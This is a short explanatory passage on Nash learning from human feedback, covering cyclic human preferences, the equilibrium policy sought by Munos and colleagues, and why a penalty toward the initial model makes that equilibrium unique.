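Nash learning from human feedback uses an equilibrium for a different purpose, which is to handle preferences that can't be reduced to scores. Language models commonly learn from people who compare pairs of answers, and the usual method turns these comparisons into a score for each answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that preferences can form cycles, which no set of scores can represent. For example, two-thirds of people might prefer answer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds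 C to A.

Munos and colleagues, in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), therefore look for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. In the example, a policy that always answers A loses to C two-thirds of the time, while one that chooses each answer with probability 1/3 wins exactly half the time against all three. The two players' chances of winning add up to 1, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out, so the minimax theorem applies. Adding a penalty for moving away from the initial model makes the equilibrium unique, and both players then use the same policy. For tabular policies, the final policy from Munos and colleagues' algorithm reaches this equilibrium, not just the average of its policies.

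The opponent here is another policy trained to please the same people. The equilibrium therefore protects against a rival they like better, but it doesn't guarantee protection against a user who disguises a harmful request.
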